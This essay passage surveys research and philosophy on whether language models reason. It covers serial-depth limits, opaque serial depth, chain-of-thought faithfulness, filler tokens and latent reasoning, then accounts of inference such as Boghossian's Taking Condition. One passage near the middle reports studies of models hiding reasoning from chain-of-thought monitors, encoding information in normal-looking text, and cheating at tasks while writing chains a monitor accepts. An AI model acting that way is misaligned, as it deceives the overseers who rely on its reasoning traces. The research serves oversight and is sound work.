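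*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) applies the same reasoning to permutations of five objects. A transformer of fixed depth can solve the problem if it writes each partial result, but not if it has to answer at once (again assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ). Writing helps because the next pass receives the result as an input, which resets the result's depth to zero.

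These theorems imply that for any given network some lists are too long, but they don't establish how long. Pairing takes ten rounds for 1,024 shuffles and only 20 for a million, so a network with several dozen layers might well be deep enough to do it.

A network with the capacity for a method will not necessarily learn it. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, ordinary training produced shallow solutions for a wide variety of automata, but these were fragile and did badly on unfamiliar inputs, including sequences of a new length. Training networks to write out the states, while favouring recent tokens, could steer them towards the step-by-step method instead.

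### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) measures how many operations an actual network can do in sequence without producing anything readable. It treats the whole process of answering as one circuit and marks the points that a person can read. The opaque serial depth is the greatest circuit depth between one readable point and the next.

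In an ordinary language model every token is readable, so the count of opaque serial depth restarts at each one. The written derivation of 47 × 83 took 33 sequential forward passes, but its opaque serial depth is that of a single pass.

The rules allow two kinds of gate. One combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, and the other applies a simple function to one number. Adding n numbers therefore takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

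First hidden layer: 1 (multiply) + 1 (set negatives to zero) = 2
Second hidden layer: 1 (multiply) + 2 (add four numbers) + 1 (set negatives to zero) = 4
Output: 1 (multiply) + 2 (add four numbers) = 3
Total: 2 + 4 + 3 = 9

For Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model with 27 billion parameters, the same method gives 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20, and at the model's maximum of 131,072 tokens the total is 11,662.

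A model with a depth of 11,662 can take far fewer than 11,662 steps of reasoning in one pass. Most of the operations counted in that depth multiply, add or rescale numbers, and even a simple step of reasoning, such as applying one shuffle to a row of cups, would use many of them.

It is also only an upper bound. The true depth is the minimum over all reasonably sized circuits that compute the same function, and in general nobody can find that minimum. Any one circuit gives a bound, and a poorly arranged circuit gives a looser one. When Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated the bound for Gemma 3 27B with a program instead of by hand, it rose to 14,856 for the same network. One reason was that the program counted some additions as separate rounds, even though they fit into a sum the network was already computing.

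The calculation doesn't depend on the parameters learned in training, only on the wiring. If every weight leading to the output of the tiny network were zero, the output would always be zero and would need no depth, but the bound would still be 9. So the figure for Gemma limits what the model could do unseen in one pass, but doesn't show how much of that depth it uses. Measuring that requires experiments like those that found 21, 42 and 49 inside Opus 4.5.

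The measure also depends on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone, and looking at how the text was produced. A model that learned to write by imitating people probably uses words in their normal sense, but heavy training on getting answers right could weaken that tendency.

### Whether the text is the derivation

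A chain of thought can do necessary work, but any particular chain may not have done so. Hong and colleagues' probes suggested that models sometimes wrote out a correct multiplication but got the answer another way.

Some experiments test whether a model's written steps mention what influenced its answer. The experimenter puts a hint about the answer in the prompt. If the model then switches to the hinted answer, it has probably relied on the hint, and an accurate account of its reasoning would mention it. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) summarises the results of Chen and colleagues (2025), who tested models trained to reason at length. In many settings, these models mentioned the hints they had relied on less than 20% of the time, though they did so much more often in others.

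Brauer and colleagues review other studies with similar findings. Turpin and colleagues planted a bias in the worked examples that preceded a question, and the models wrote plausible explanations that didn't mention it. Arcuschin and colleagues found that models asked to compare two things could make up explanations after the fact, even when the prompts were realistic and contained no planted bias.

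If models generally settled on an answer before they began to write, all their text might be explanation after the fact. In *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for such early answers in Qwen3-32B and in a smaller model that they trained on the test tasks. They used a probe to predict the final answer from the model's activations at each point in a chain of thought. The 12 tasks ranged from general knowledge to parity, which means determining whether a certain digit occurs an odd or even number of times in a list.

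On parity, the probe gave the right answer a probability of about 50%, no better than chance, until the model had counted the last digit. That probability then rose to 97% for the smaller model and 94% for Qwen3-32B. A probe can miss information that is present, but the models also did little better than chance on parity when they had to answer without writing. Both results suggest that the models hadn't computed the answer until the written count was complete.

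On general-knowledge questions, by contrast, the probe could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of the chain, though less accurately than the model could answer if asked directly. Xu and colleagues interpret this early signal as a vague impression of the answer rather than the result of a plan.

They also used the signal to decide when a chain was unnecessary. If the probe was confident after five tokens, the model stopped writing its chain and answered directly. Qwen3-32B skipped the chain on 16.2% of questions in a common-sense test, 12.4% in a general-knowledge test, and none in the parity task. The average over all 12 tasks was only 2.8%, and accuracy fell by 0.03 percentage points. So the chain made no difference to the answer for at least some questions.

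The probes gave little evidence that models plan the chain itself. Xu and colleagues mostly failed to predict its total length from the first tokens. They succeeded on parity, but a parity chain's length is typically proportional to the length of the list, so a model can estimate it roughly without planning the chain.

### Dots instead of steps

A model can also compute something useful while it writes nothing meaningful. Brauer and colleagues put filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, between a question and the place for its answer. They tested two large, openly available models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on four kinds of question:

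- one fact and a sum, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93
- two facts and a sum, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon added together
- a letter of an unstated name, such as the last letter of the capital of Haryana
- a short chain of equations, for example: if ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?

| Question | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
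|---|---|---|
| One fact and a sum | 54%, 72% | – |
| Two facts and a sum | 21%, 24% | 27%, 36% |
| Letter of an unstated name | 61%, 70% | 69%, 75% |
| Chain of equations | 31%, 61% | 18%, 36% |

Dots, numbers and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler on the first task, while scrambled sequences worked less well. Filler placed before the question did not help. A third model, Qwen 3 480B, improved slightly on the letter questions and not at all on addition. In a 2023 experiment, commercial models gained nothing from filler, so the ability seems fairly new. Small networks could learn it earlier, but only with training designed for it.

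Brauer and colleagues then looked at what the dots contained. They used the logit lens, which takes activations from earlier layers and applies the model's final step of choosing a word to them. In the questions with two facts, the first number appeared at the early dots and the second at later ones. When the model was right, their sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it was wrong, both numbers were usually there but the sum was missing.

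To test whether the model used these activations, the researchers took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the activations at the dots from the first question into the second. The first question's answer typically rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible answers to the second, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. For the chains of equations, it rose from 236th to 15th place, and the model gave it 6.4% of the time. The activations at the dots clearly influence the answer, but the low rates suggest that the model also has other ways of reaching it.

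Dots take up as many forward passes as words, but they don't add serial depth in the way that written steps do. In a transformer, information passes from earlier layers to later ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. It can get from a late layer back to an early one only through the token that the model writes. A dot is the same whatever the model has computed, so it carries nothing back. Extra dots still let the model do more work in parallel. When the model writes an intermediate result such as 21, its early layers can use that result in the next forward pass.

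The activations are consistent with this. For the chains of equations, Brauer and colleagues compared answers given at once, after 25 dots, and with written steps. With dots, the intermediate values appeared at the same sequence of depths as in a single pass, but spread over more positions. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. They add that this comparison covers only one task and doesn't prove that the two methods are different algorithms.

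Brauer and colleagues could often read the hidden values without knowing the right answer. A program collected the words and numbers that the lens found at the dots, and a second language model used them to guess the hidden values. On questions that the first model had answered correctly, the better of two guessers found the hidden values 82–94% of the time. Some of this success came from the guesser's knowledge of the subject. On DeepSeek's two-fact questions, it was still right in 39% of cases after the researchers had replaced the true numbers with random ones. The researchers also chose questions whose hidden values could each be named with one word or number, and the method needs access to the model's activations.

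### Easy questions and hard ones

The evidence about hints and dots seems to count against treating a chain of thought as a derivation, while the theorems and the parity results support doing so. These findings are compatible because they concern different questions. If a model can find the answer within one pass, its text may describe something other than how it found the answer. If the answer needs more sequential steps than one pass allows, later steps have to get earlier results from the text.

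A hint makes even a hard question easy, because the model can take the answer from the prompt instead of deriving it, and so doesn't need the written steps. A low rate of mentioning hints is therefore good evidence that a reader can't assume a convincing chain of steps produced the answer, but it is poor evidence about a model that tracks 1,024 shuffles by writing out each order.

Emmons and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could hide what they were doing from a monitor reading their chain of thought, as did researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the experimenters chose tasks that a model could do well only with a chain of thought, then looked for prompts that would make it hide what it was doing. The models struggled to hide it and still do the task. Brauer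 and colleagues report that Emmons and colleagues argue that models need significant help to evade a monitor under these conditions.

This reply has limits, because even where a chain is necessary, its words need not have their ordinary meaning. In theory, a transformer can hide information in text that looks entirely normal, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that training a model to do so would eventually work. Baker and colleagues found that a model trained strongly against a monitor of its chain of thought could learn to keep cheating at its task while writing a chain that the monitor accepted.

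A necessary chain may also be an incomplete explanation. A list of 1,024 cup orders shows every intermediate state but not how the model got from one to the next. The list is still a derivation, because a reader can check each line against the shuffles in the question. But a chain of thought about a medical diagnosis may leave out the rule that connects two lines, when the reader needs that rule to follow the step.

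No one can tell from the question alone whether a model's answer depends on its written steps. The cups problem requires more depth as the list grows, but a particular model's limit depends on what it has learned, and fillers can change that limit too. The direct test is to change a written step and see whether the answer changes too, as Hong and colleagues did with partial products.

### Steps in sequence without words

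A continuous latent chain lies between a fast answer and a written derivation. The model runs many forward passes in sequence before it answers, feeding the final activation from each pass back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. This returns the last layer's result to the first layer, which a row of filler dots can't do. It also avoids the delay of writing sentences, but leaves no text for a reader to check.

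The chain as a whole can be far deeper than one pass. If nobody can read the latent steps, the bound on opaque serial depth grows in proportion to their number. For a network the size of Gemma 3 27B, ten such steps would raise the bound from about 12,000 to well over 100,000. As with a single pass, the network may use less depth than the bound allows.

In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) examined what happens in small networks trained with a method called CODI. The same network learns to solve problems both by writing out the steps and by taking a fixed number of latent steps. Training also pushes its activations just before the answer to be similar in both cases.

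The task was to start with a number, multiply it by the next input, add 1, keep the remainder after division by 50, and repeat:

s_t = s_{t−1} · x_t + 1 (mod 50)

With the inputs 4, 9 and 6, the first state is 4, the second is 4 × 9 + 1 = 37, and the third is 37 × 6 + 1 = 223, which leaves 23. The standard network had three layers and took six latent steps.

For problems with two updates, like this one, the intermediate state (here 37) was readable throughout the latent steps. When Liang and Pan replaced the activations at the first latent step with those from a problem with a different intermediate state, the network gave the other problem's answer 80% of the time. The same swap worked 90% of the time at the marker just before the latent steps, and hardly ever by the fifth step. So the network had largely computed the intermediate state before the latent steps began, and seems to have used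 the early ones to hold it. The last input influenced the answer by a separate route.

With three updates, both intermediate states usually appeared, in the right order. With four or more, the network no longer went through the states one by one, and only the last one or two states before the answer were readable. The same was true of problems with 31 updates, and varying the number of latent steps from 1 to 20 made little difference.

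Liang and Pan attribute this to the information lost during the task. Multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after division by 50 gives 30 whether the state was 3, 8 or 13, so the difference between those states is lost. With a modulus of 50, 59% of the possible inputs merge some states in this way, so a network can do fairly well by following only the last few updates. With a prime modulus such as 41, no input merges any states, and the result depends on the whole history.

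They compared three small networks on problems with up to 32 inputs:

| Modulus | Written steps | Latent steps | No steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 100% | 9% | 5% |
| 43 (prime) | 29% | 9% | 5% |
| 46 | 94% | 17% | 6% |
| 48 | 100% | 91% | 46% |
| 50 | 100% | 44% | 26% |

Latent steps helped a lot when states merged often, but hardly at all for prime moduli, where the last intermediate state also stopped being readable. The result for 46 was poor too, although 46 isn't prime. This fits the explanation, because few inputs merge states much with that modulus. The explanation doesn't cover the written chain's one bad result, at 43.

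In a second task, each input selected one of eight fixed functions on 50 states. When all eight were permutations, so that no two states ever merged, the task was the cups problem with more states, and the readable trace again disappeared on long problems. The latent chain broke down on the kind of task where serial steps should matter most, even though it had enough passes to take them.

These are three-layer networks trained with one method on artificial tasks, and a different design might do better. But larger models have also had trouble. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. Accuracy was 60.5% with written steps, 34.1% with direct answers, and 32.7% with Coconut, the best-known method for continuous latent chains. Coconut's extra passes therefore did not improve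 accuracy over direct answers.

Amos and colleagues propose a compromise in which a small added module writes short thoughts in ordinary words while the model reads a question. A second module compresses each thought into a list of numbers and adds it to the next part of the input. Because the thoughts are in words, trainers can set a definite target for each step and readers can inspect them. This version scored 42.2% on the same problems and was 2.7 times as fast as writing the steps in full.

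The compromise did better than an ordinary chain of thought on parity. Both models were trained on sequences of up to 40 operations and made no errors at those lengths. On test sequences of 40 to 100 operations, the compromise was still right every time, while the ordinary chain of thought was right on 64%. Writing out steps gives a model enough serial depth for a longer problem, but the model must also have learned a step it can keep repeating.

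## Accounts that require the reasoner to see why the conclusion follows

When a model writes out a running parity, a reader can check that each line follows from the one before. Some philosophers think that producing such lines is not enough for reasoning, and that the reasoner must also see, in some sense, that each line follows and write it for that reason.

The most discussed version of this idea is from Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*. In his example, someone remembers that it rained last night, knows that the streets are wet if it rained, and concludes that the streets are wet. This thought is quick and needs little attention, but it is also conscious and voluntary, so he places it between System 1 and System 2 and calls it System 1.5. He proposes that any inference at this level or above must meet the Taking Condition. As Wright (2013) quotes it in *Comment on Paul Boghossian,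 "What is inference"*, inferring involves the thinker "taking his premises to support his conclusion" and drawing the conclusion "because of that fact".

The "because" matters, since someone can take premises to support a conclusion without inferring it from them. For example, a man might accept that last night's rain is good evidence of wet streets, but his only reason for believing the streets are wet might be that he has looked out of the window.

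### Reasons for the condition

One thought can cause another without supporting it. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, describes a depressive who, whenever he thinks about how much fun he is having, goes on to think about how much suffering there is in the world. The content of the first thought causes the second, but he hasn't inferred the second from the first. On Boghossian's account, this is because he doesn't take the first to support the second.

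Boghossian also argues from responsibility. People criticise each other for jumping to conclusions, but nobody blames a person directly for digesting badly, because they don't control it. He infers that reasoning must be an action, something a person does with an aim and a view about how to achieve it. The aim is to work out what one has reason to believe, and the view comes from taking the premises to support the conclusion.

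His third argument concerns the size of a step. He says that Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the basic axioms of arithmetic, but someone who jumped straight from one to the other would have no good reason to believe the theorem. A good reasoner needs some appreciation that the conclusion follows. This matters for fast answers because the product of two nine-digit numbers also follows from the rules of arithmetic, and nobody can see at a glance that it does.

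It would also be absurd to say, "It rained last night, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think so." Boghossian can explain this, because "so" expresses that the speaker takes the rain to support the conclusion, and the last clause withdraws that. *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) argues that a theory of inference must explain this kind of absurdity but need not satisfy the Taking Condition itself.

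Boghossian quickly concludes that a computer's "inferences" are not inferences in his sense, because people hold its designers, builders or users responsible for what it does, and never the computer. He also excludes the human visual system and, more tentatively, animals. The argument from responsibility applies equally to a machine's written derivation and its fast answer, so it gives no reason to count only one of them as reasoning. The conclusion also partly reflects his choice of topic, since he says he is picking out the notion that matters for judging people's rationality and allows that a weaker notion may fit animals and machines.

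### The tortoise and the missing move

If a taking is a belief, it leads to a regress that Lewis Carroll described in 1895 in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. The tortoise accepts the premises of a simple argument but won't draw the conclusion until he has also accepted that it follows. Achilles adds this to the list of premises, and the tortoise then asks why he should draw the conclusion from the longer list. With the rain argument, the list would begin:

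1. There was rain last night.
2. If there was rain last night, the streets are wet.
3. If 1 and 2 are true, the streets are wet.
4. If 1, 2 and 3 are true, the streets are wet.

The list can grow forever without the tortoise concluding that the streets are wet. Each new line adds another premise he accepts, but he still has to infer the conclusion from the premises. If every inference required a further belief that it was valid, nobody could ever infer anything.

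Every derivation, even a detailed one on paper, contains steps that are not themselves derived. For example, the step from 3,760 and 141 to 3,901 uses the rules of column addition. Someone could write out those rules as an extra line, but would still have to apply them to these two numbers. Adding another line to state that the rules apply here would raise the same problem. A program that checks proofs avoids it because its rules are instructions that the computer executes, not extra lines in the proof. Smaller steps are easier to check, but each one is still taken without being derived.

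So a fast answer can't be disqualified as reasoning just because it is an underived move, since every derivation also depends on underived moves. But not every underived move has to be reasoning. A network that outputs the product of two nine-digit numbers at once makes one large move where a written derivation makes many small ones. A defender of the Taking Condition can say that only the small moves are simple enough for anyone to see that they are right.

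### Can a taking avoid the regress?

Boghossian sees two places where the regress could start. The thinker must come to take the premises to support the conclusion, and this taking must then guide the thinker to the conclusion. If either stage requires an inference, every inference requires another one before it.

For the first stage, he appeals to intuition. Someone who considers the rain argument has a vivid impression, without needing a further argument, that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. For the second, he gives the example of a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right. This general intention controls each stroke without further reasoning. In quick inferences the taking is tacit, like the rules for operating a phone, which a new owner follows deliberately at first and later without thinking. She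 still has the rules, since she goes back to them when something goes wrong.

Both answers have met objections. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, points out that the tennis player hits a backhand only because he also believes that the ball is coming to his left. Combining that belief with the general intention looks just like an inference. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, discusses an argument by the philosopher Marcus that intuitions don't stop the regress. If an inference needs something to support it, the intuition that supports it needs support too, for the same reasons.

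Wright thinks the condition should go. His argument has five steps:

1. Suppose that every inference needs a state registering that the premises support the conclusion. Its content is either a general rule or a claim about this particular inference.
2. If it is a general rule, the thinker has to infer that this case falls under it.
3. If it is a claim about this inference, the thinker has to get it from somewhere. People can make endlessly many different inferences, so they would have to infer each such claim from something more general.
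4. Either way, every inference needs an earlier one, unless some states can guide thought without a further taking.
5. If some states can do that, there is no good reason to deny that the premises of an inference can do it too.

Moving the process below consciousness doesn't help, since a brain can't complete an infinite series of steps any more than a person can.

Wright's alternative, the Simple Proposal, is that a person infers q from p if she accepts p and moves to accept q for the reason that she accepts p, and for no other reason. He compares this to someone who goes to the kitchen because she wants a beer and believes there is some in the fridge. Her desire and belief fully explain the trip, without any further belief that people should do what satisfies their desires. She conforms to that principle without following it as a rule, and someone who regularly failed to conform would not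 count as having such desires and beliefs. Wright suggests that basic rules of inference work the same way.

Wright doesn't discuss neural networks, but his view suggests a test for them. A network accepts that Dallas is in Texas only if that information affects its other answers in the right way. Karmim and colleagues' networks could state separate facts about invented people but almost never combine them, which gives us reason to doubt that they accepted those facts in Wright's sense. Claude 3.5 Haiku does better on this test, because replacing Texas with California changed its answer from Austin to Sacramento.

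Wright admits that his proposal doesn't account for invalid inferences. For example, some people conclude from "if it rained, the streets are wet" and "it didn't rain" that the streets are dry. This still counts as an inference, but the comparison with action doesn't explain why, because conforming to an invalid pattern can't be part of what it takes to have beliefs. The proposal also depends on the idea of acting for a reason, which philosophers have not managed to explain in naturalistic terms.

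A compromise is to still require a taking but set a much lower standard for what counts as one. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, hold that a rule built into a system's architecture can provide an implicit taking just by guiding the transition.

### People who can't say what they responded to

Siegel, in *Inference without Reckoning*, argues against the idea behind the Taking Condition that people can tell what they are inferring from and why. She imagines a customer in a post office queue who listens to the clerk and is struck by the thought that the clerk is kind. The customer is responding to the clerk's tone of voice, expression and way of handling packages, but couldn't name any of these.

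Siegel argues that a customer who judges a clerk to be kind, without being able to say what the judgment is based on, is still making an inference, because the judgment can be well or badly founded depending on what it responds to. If it responds to how carefully the clerk handles packages, and she is careful only out of habit, the customer has a poor reason to think her kind.

One reply is that the customer at least senses that something about the clerk supports the judgment. Siegel answers that this vague sense can't explain the judgment, because the customer has it only through responding to the particular features. Another reply is that the customer is in a hidden state that represents exactly those features as indicating kindness. But a state the customer can't become aware of doesn't provide the self-awareness that motivated the condition, and it is hard to say what else it adds.

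Without takings, Siegel needs another way to separate inference from association. She suggests that association responds to a concept, whereas inference responds to a claim. Someone who sees the sky growing dark may remember to buy lightbulbs because "dark" makes them think of "light". Any other thought about darkness could have had the same effect. By this standard, a network that produced "Austin" whenever "Dallas" appeared would only be associating. Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer also depended on features that led it to name a capital, which suggests that it was responding to more than the city's name. Siegel doesn't claim to say exactly what makes a response inferential.

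Smithies starts from what people ordinarily know. Suppose you have planned a bike ride with a friend and hear that rain is forecast. You go to bed wondering how your friend will react, and wake up knowing that the ride is off. His argument is roughly this:

1. You know that your friend will cancel.
2. You know it only because you know the forecast and know how your friend reacts to rain.
3. If you know something because you know other things in this way, you have inferred it.
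4. You inferred it without representing that the forecast and your friend's habits support the conclusion.

So inference doesn't require the reasoner to take the premises to support the conclusion. Smithies adds the case of a toddler who hears the front door open and says "Dada!" The child knows who is there, but probably has no concept of one thing supporting another.

Boghossian could reject the first premise and say that you have only a reliable belief, which Smithies considers an unnecessary concession to scepticism. He could instead reject the third. In a 2019 chapter that Smithies quotes, he says that when something suddenly strikes a person as true, it is natural to say they have an intuition. On this view, their earlier experience caused the intuition, but they didn't infer it. Smithies objects that the quality of the earlier beliefs matters too. If you had only guessed how your friend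 reacts to rain, you wouldn't know that the ride was off, even if the guess was right.

The remaining option is to reject the fourth premise and say that you tacitly took your premises to support your conclusion. Smithies grants that reflective adults usually believe, at least in the background, that their premises support their conclusions. But he thinks this belief sometimes comes from their readiness to draw the conclusion, and then it can't also guide them in drawing it. Boghossian is less worried about children. He suggests that they may grasp a general notion of "follows from" by the age of three or four, but he is reluctant to rest much on claims about poorly understood minds.

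One way to look for tacit takings is to check whether the reasoner can recover the rules, as the phone's owner can. Tsilivis and colleagues' mixture-trained networks resemble the owner in one respect, because they could still write out every state, while the networks trained by gradual deletion could not. But being able to write out the states doesn't prove that a network uses the same rules when it answers quickly.

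The strongest point in favour of takings was that they separate inference from association, but Smithies argues that they don't do this either. Suppose the depressive wrongly takes his having fun to support the claim that the world is full of suffering. The premise and the taking might together set off the thought that he is the King of Spain, by pure association. They could just as easily set off the thought about suffering that way, and he would then have the premise, the taking and the conclusion without having made an inference. To rule this out, Boghossian has to say that the taking must cause the conclusion in the right way, just as his critics have to say that the premises must.

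### A feeling that the step is sound

In *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, Shea agrees with Boghossian about the experience of reasoning but thinks he is wrong to explain it by a belief or an intuition. When people follow a simple argument, they usually have some sense that the conclusion follows. Shea proposes that this is a feeling of reliability, a simple signal that accompanies the step and roughly tracks how dependable steps of that kind are. A person can have this feeling without any concept of reliability.

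One argument about a card is "If it is green at the top, it is red at the bottom. It is green at the top. So it is red at the bottom." Another is "If it is blue at the top, it is yellow at the bottom. It is not yellow at the bottom. So it is not blue at the top." Both are valid, but most people find the second less smooth. On Shea's account, the second argument produces a weaker feeling of reliability, which makes people more likely to stop and check.

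The proposal avoids the regress because the feeling only has to be accurate often enough, and nobody has to justify it before relying on it. The premises trigger both the move to the conclusion and the feeling. The feeling therefore doesn't start the inference, but it then affects whether the person accepts the conclusion, how confident they are and whether they think further. Experience adjusts the feeling, for example when a way of reasoning leads to contradictions or when other people object.

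Much of this is still a hypothesis. Psychologists have measured people's confidence in perceptions, memories and the conclusions of arguments, and have shown that low confidence prompts further thought. They have not measured a separate feeling about the inferential step. The feelings they have measured are also imperfect guides, since they depend heavily on how easily an answer comes to mind. Shea leaves open whether a step has to produce a feeling about it to count as an inference.

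Melis goes further and suggests that these feelings could form part of an unreflective kind of taking, which also requires the thinker to be sensitive to whether the premises support the conclusion. He describes Sam, who hates Real Madrid and infers from Barcelona's win that Real Madrid lost. The two teams were playing each other, so the premise does support the conclusion, but Sam would have drawn the same conclusion from almost anything. However confident she felt, she wouldn't be responding to the reason she had.

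### Confidence signals in a network

A language model might give the digits of 3,901 a combined probability of 97%. That probability concerns the answer, whereas a taking, or a feeling of the kind Shea describes, concerns the step from the question to the answer.

A tester could separate a signal about the inference step from confidence in the conclusion by using the earlier syllogism about penguins that can fly. The signal should be high, because the conclusion follows from the premises, while confidence in the conclusion should be low. For a true conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises, the reverse should hold. A signal that was high whenever the conclusion was plausible would not measure whether the premises support it.

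The signal would also have to affect what the system does. On Shea's account, a low value should make the system hold back, check or look for more information, and repeated failures should lower the value for similar steps. Researchers could test this by altering the signal while keeping the question the same. If nothing else changed, the signal would only be a record that someone outside the network could read.

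Xu and colleagues came close to building such a control when they used a probe's confidence to decide whether Qwen3-32B should continue its chain of thought. But that confidence was about the answer, and a program outside the model acted on it. A network's parameters also stay fixed in ordinary use, so one bad result doesn't make it more cautious the next time, though training could provide that kind of adjustment.

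Even a signal that passed all these tests might not satisfy Boghossian, who requires thinkers to draw the conclusion because they take the premises to support it. In Shea's account, the premises start the move to the conclusion and the feeling only regulates it. Still, if a system withheld every answer with a low signal, it would give the remaining answers partly because their signals were high, though this is a weaker sense of "because" than Boghossian has in mind.

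A written justification is poor evidence of such a signal. Boghossian treats people's ability to put "so" or "therefore" before their conclusions as a sign of tacit taking. But language models learn to use these words from human text, whether or not they have any such internal signal. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, said it had carried the 1 in an addition when it had not. A written sentence also could not be the taking itself. If a model writes "these partial products support 3,901", it has added another line to the tortoise's list and still has to move to the answer.

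### The expert as a test case

Any definition of reasoning that excludes fast answers should also be tested against human experts. An experienced doctor, for example, might glance at a patient and think at once of an underactive thyroid. Her judgment is quick, depends on years of training and involves no steps, and she may not be able to say which signs prompted it. Any of these features that disqualifies the network would also disqualify her.

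| What the account requires | Network's fast answer | Doctor's snap judgment |
|---|---|---|
| A taking, explicit or tacit, by a responsible thinker | No, because nobody holds it responsible | Only if a tacit taking guides her |
| Premises that are the thinker's actual reasons | Only if it has beliefs and acts for reasons | Yes, if what she saw is her reason |
| A response to information that reflects on the thinker's rationality | Only if it has rationality to assess | Yes |
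| A conclusion that depends on other things the thinker knows | Only if it knows things | Yes |
| A signal that tracks whether the step is reliable | Only if it has such a signal and uses it | Yes, if the step feels safe or doubtful to her |

The table shows that dropping the Taking Condition isn't enough for networks to count as reasoners. Wright, Siegel and Smithies all assume that there is a thinker with reasons or knowledge, and Smithies suggests that a state may belong to the thinker only if its content is accessible to consciousness. These requirements would apply equally to a model that wrote out every step.

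Boghossian's position on the doctor is less clear. In 2012 he gave intuitive verdicts on thought experiments as an example of System 1, which he set aside. His later remark about sudden convictions also suggests that he would call her judgment an intuition. He could count it as reasoning by saying that she tacitly takes her premises to support her conclusion, but if she can't recover any rule, there is little evidence that she does. He can't appeal to her ability to reflect afterwards either. When the philosopher Mark Richard proposed that people are responsible for automatic inferences because they can review the results, Boghossian replied that this makes them responsible for the output and not for the reasoning.

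A defender who says the doctor isn't reasoning has to accept that much skilled work in medicine, chess and other fields isn't reasoning either. That view is coherent, but it means "it isn't reasoning" is no longer a criticism of networks in particular. The defender also needs another reason to trust the doctor's judgment. A vivid impression isn't enough, because a first-year student may have one that is just as vivid. The obvious difference is that the doctor's impressions have usually been right. If that is a good enough reason to trust her, an equally good record on similar cases is the same kind of reason to trust a network, whether or not it reasons.

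## Accounts that look at the form of the process

A doctor may think at once of an underactive thyroid without knowing what prompted the thought. Several philosophers ask what form the transition from what she saw to the diagnosis took, including whether it followed a rule and whether the same rule would work for a different subject. Experiments can partly answer such questions about a network, but they can't do the same for questions about responsibility.

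### Bare inferential transitions

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum set the strictest standard of this kind, although they don't require inference to be slow or conscious. In one of their examples, someone absorbed in reading Descartes doesn't consciously notice the front door opening and closing, but a moment later they find themselves believing that their roommate is home. The landlord uses that door more often than the roommate does, so association alone should have suggested the landlord. But the landlord is abroad, and the reader seems to have used that fact without being aware of it.

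They also cite an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues (2012). Subjects read a sentence of the form "if p then q" for 2.5 seconds, and then p appeared for 50 milliseconds, too briefly for them to see it consciously. This made q easier to process. When q appeared instead, p did not become easier to process, although the sentence had mentioned both. A simple link between p and q would normally work in both directions, so the subjects seem to have applied a rule.

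Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call such a step a bare inferential transition. A transition from state A to state B qualifies if it meets three conditions:

1. A and B are discursive, meaning that they have parts in the way a sentence has words.
2. The system has a built-in rule that A and B fit because of their structure, whatever they are about (apart from logical words such as "if" and "not").
3. No other factor intervenes to cause the transition.

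The sentence "Bananas are often yellow" divides into words and phrases, and cutting it anywhere else leaves meaningless fragments such as "nas a". A picture of a banana has no such correct division, since every piece shows part of the scene. Pictures therefore lack the required discursive structure.

A rule that leads from "Bertha is a brown cow" to "Bertha is a cow" meets the requirement that rules be logical, because it works for any adjective and noun of this kind. A machine's built-in routine for going from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" would also be a rule, but not a logical one, because it works only for rain and streets. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also deny that the rule-based processes in early vision are inferences.

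A rule counts as built into a system if it describes what the system would do when nothing goes wrong. So a mind could have the rule but usually break it because of tiredness or injury, and another mind could usually conform to the rule without having it.

The account implies, awkwardly, that practice can turn reasoning into association without changing any of the answers. Someone can infer that apples are coloured from the premises that apples are red and that red things are coloured. After enough repetitions, the thought of red may start to trigger the thought of colour directly. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest that this would still feel like an inference but would have become an association.

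GPT-2 Small, trained to skip its written steps, learned to multiply nine-digit numbers that it had never seen together. Stored links between questions and answers can't explain this, so the network must have some more general procedure, whether or not it operates on anything like sentences. Training a network to skip its written steps therefore differs from forming an association between two particular thoughts, although the two changes look similar.

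Meeting the three conditions doesn't make a conclusion trustworthy. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, point out that a mind could have a bad rule built in, such as one that infers "it rained" from "if it rained, the streets are wet" and "the streets are wet". It would count as reasoning by this standard, but would often be wrong.

### Doing without sentences and logic

Millière and Buckner describe Shea's division of computation into two kinds, a division that requires neither sentences nor logical rules. A content-specific computation is valid only because of what its particular inputs and outputs are about. A network that maps certain patterns of pixels to the label "dog" works like this, and so does a language model that has learned to continue "Curiosity killed the" with "cat". The other kind uses the same procedure whatever the content, as a program does when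 it applies a rule of logic.

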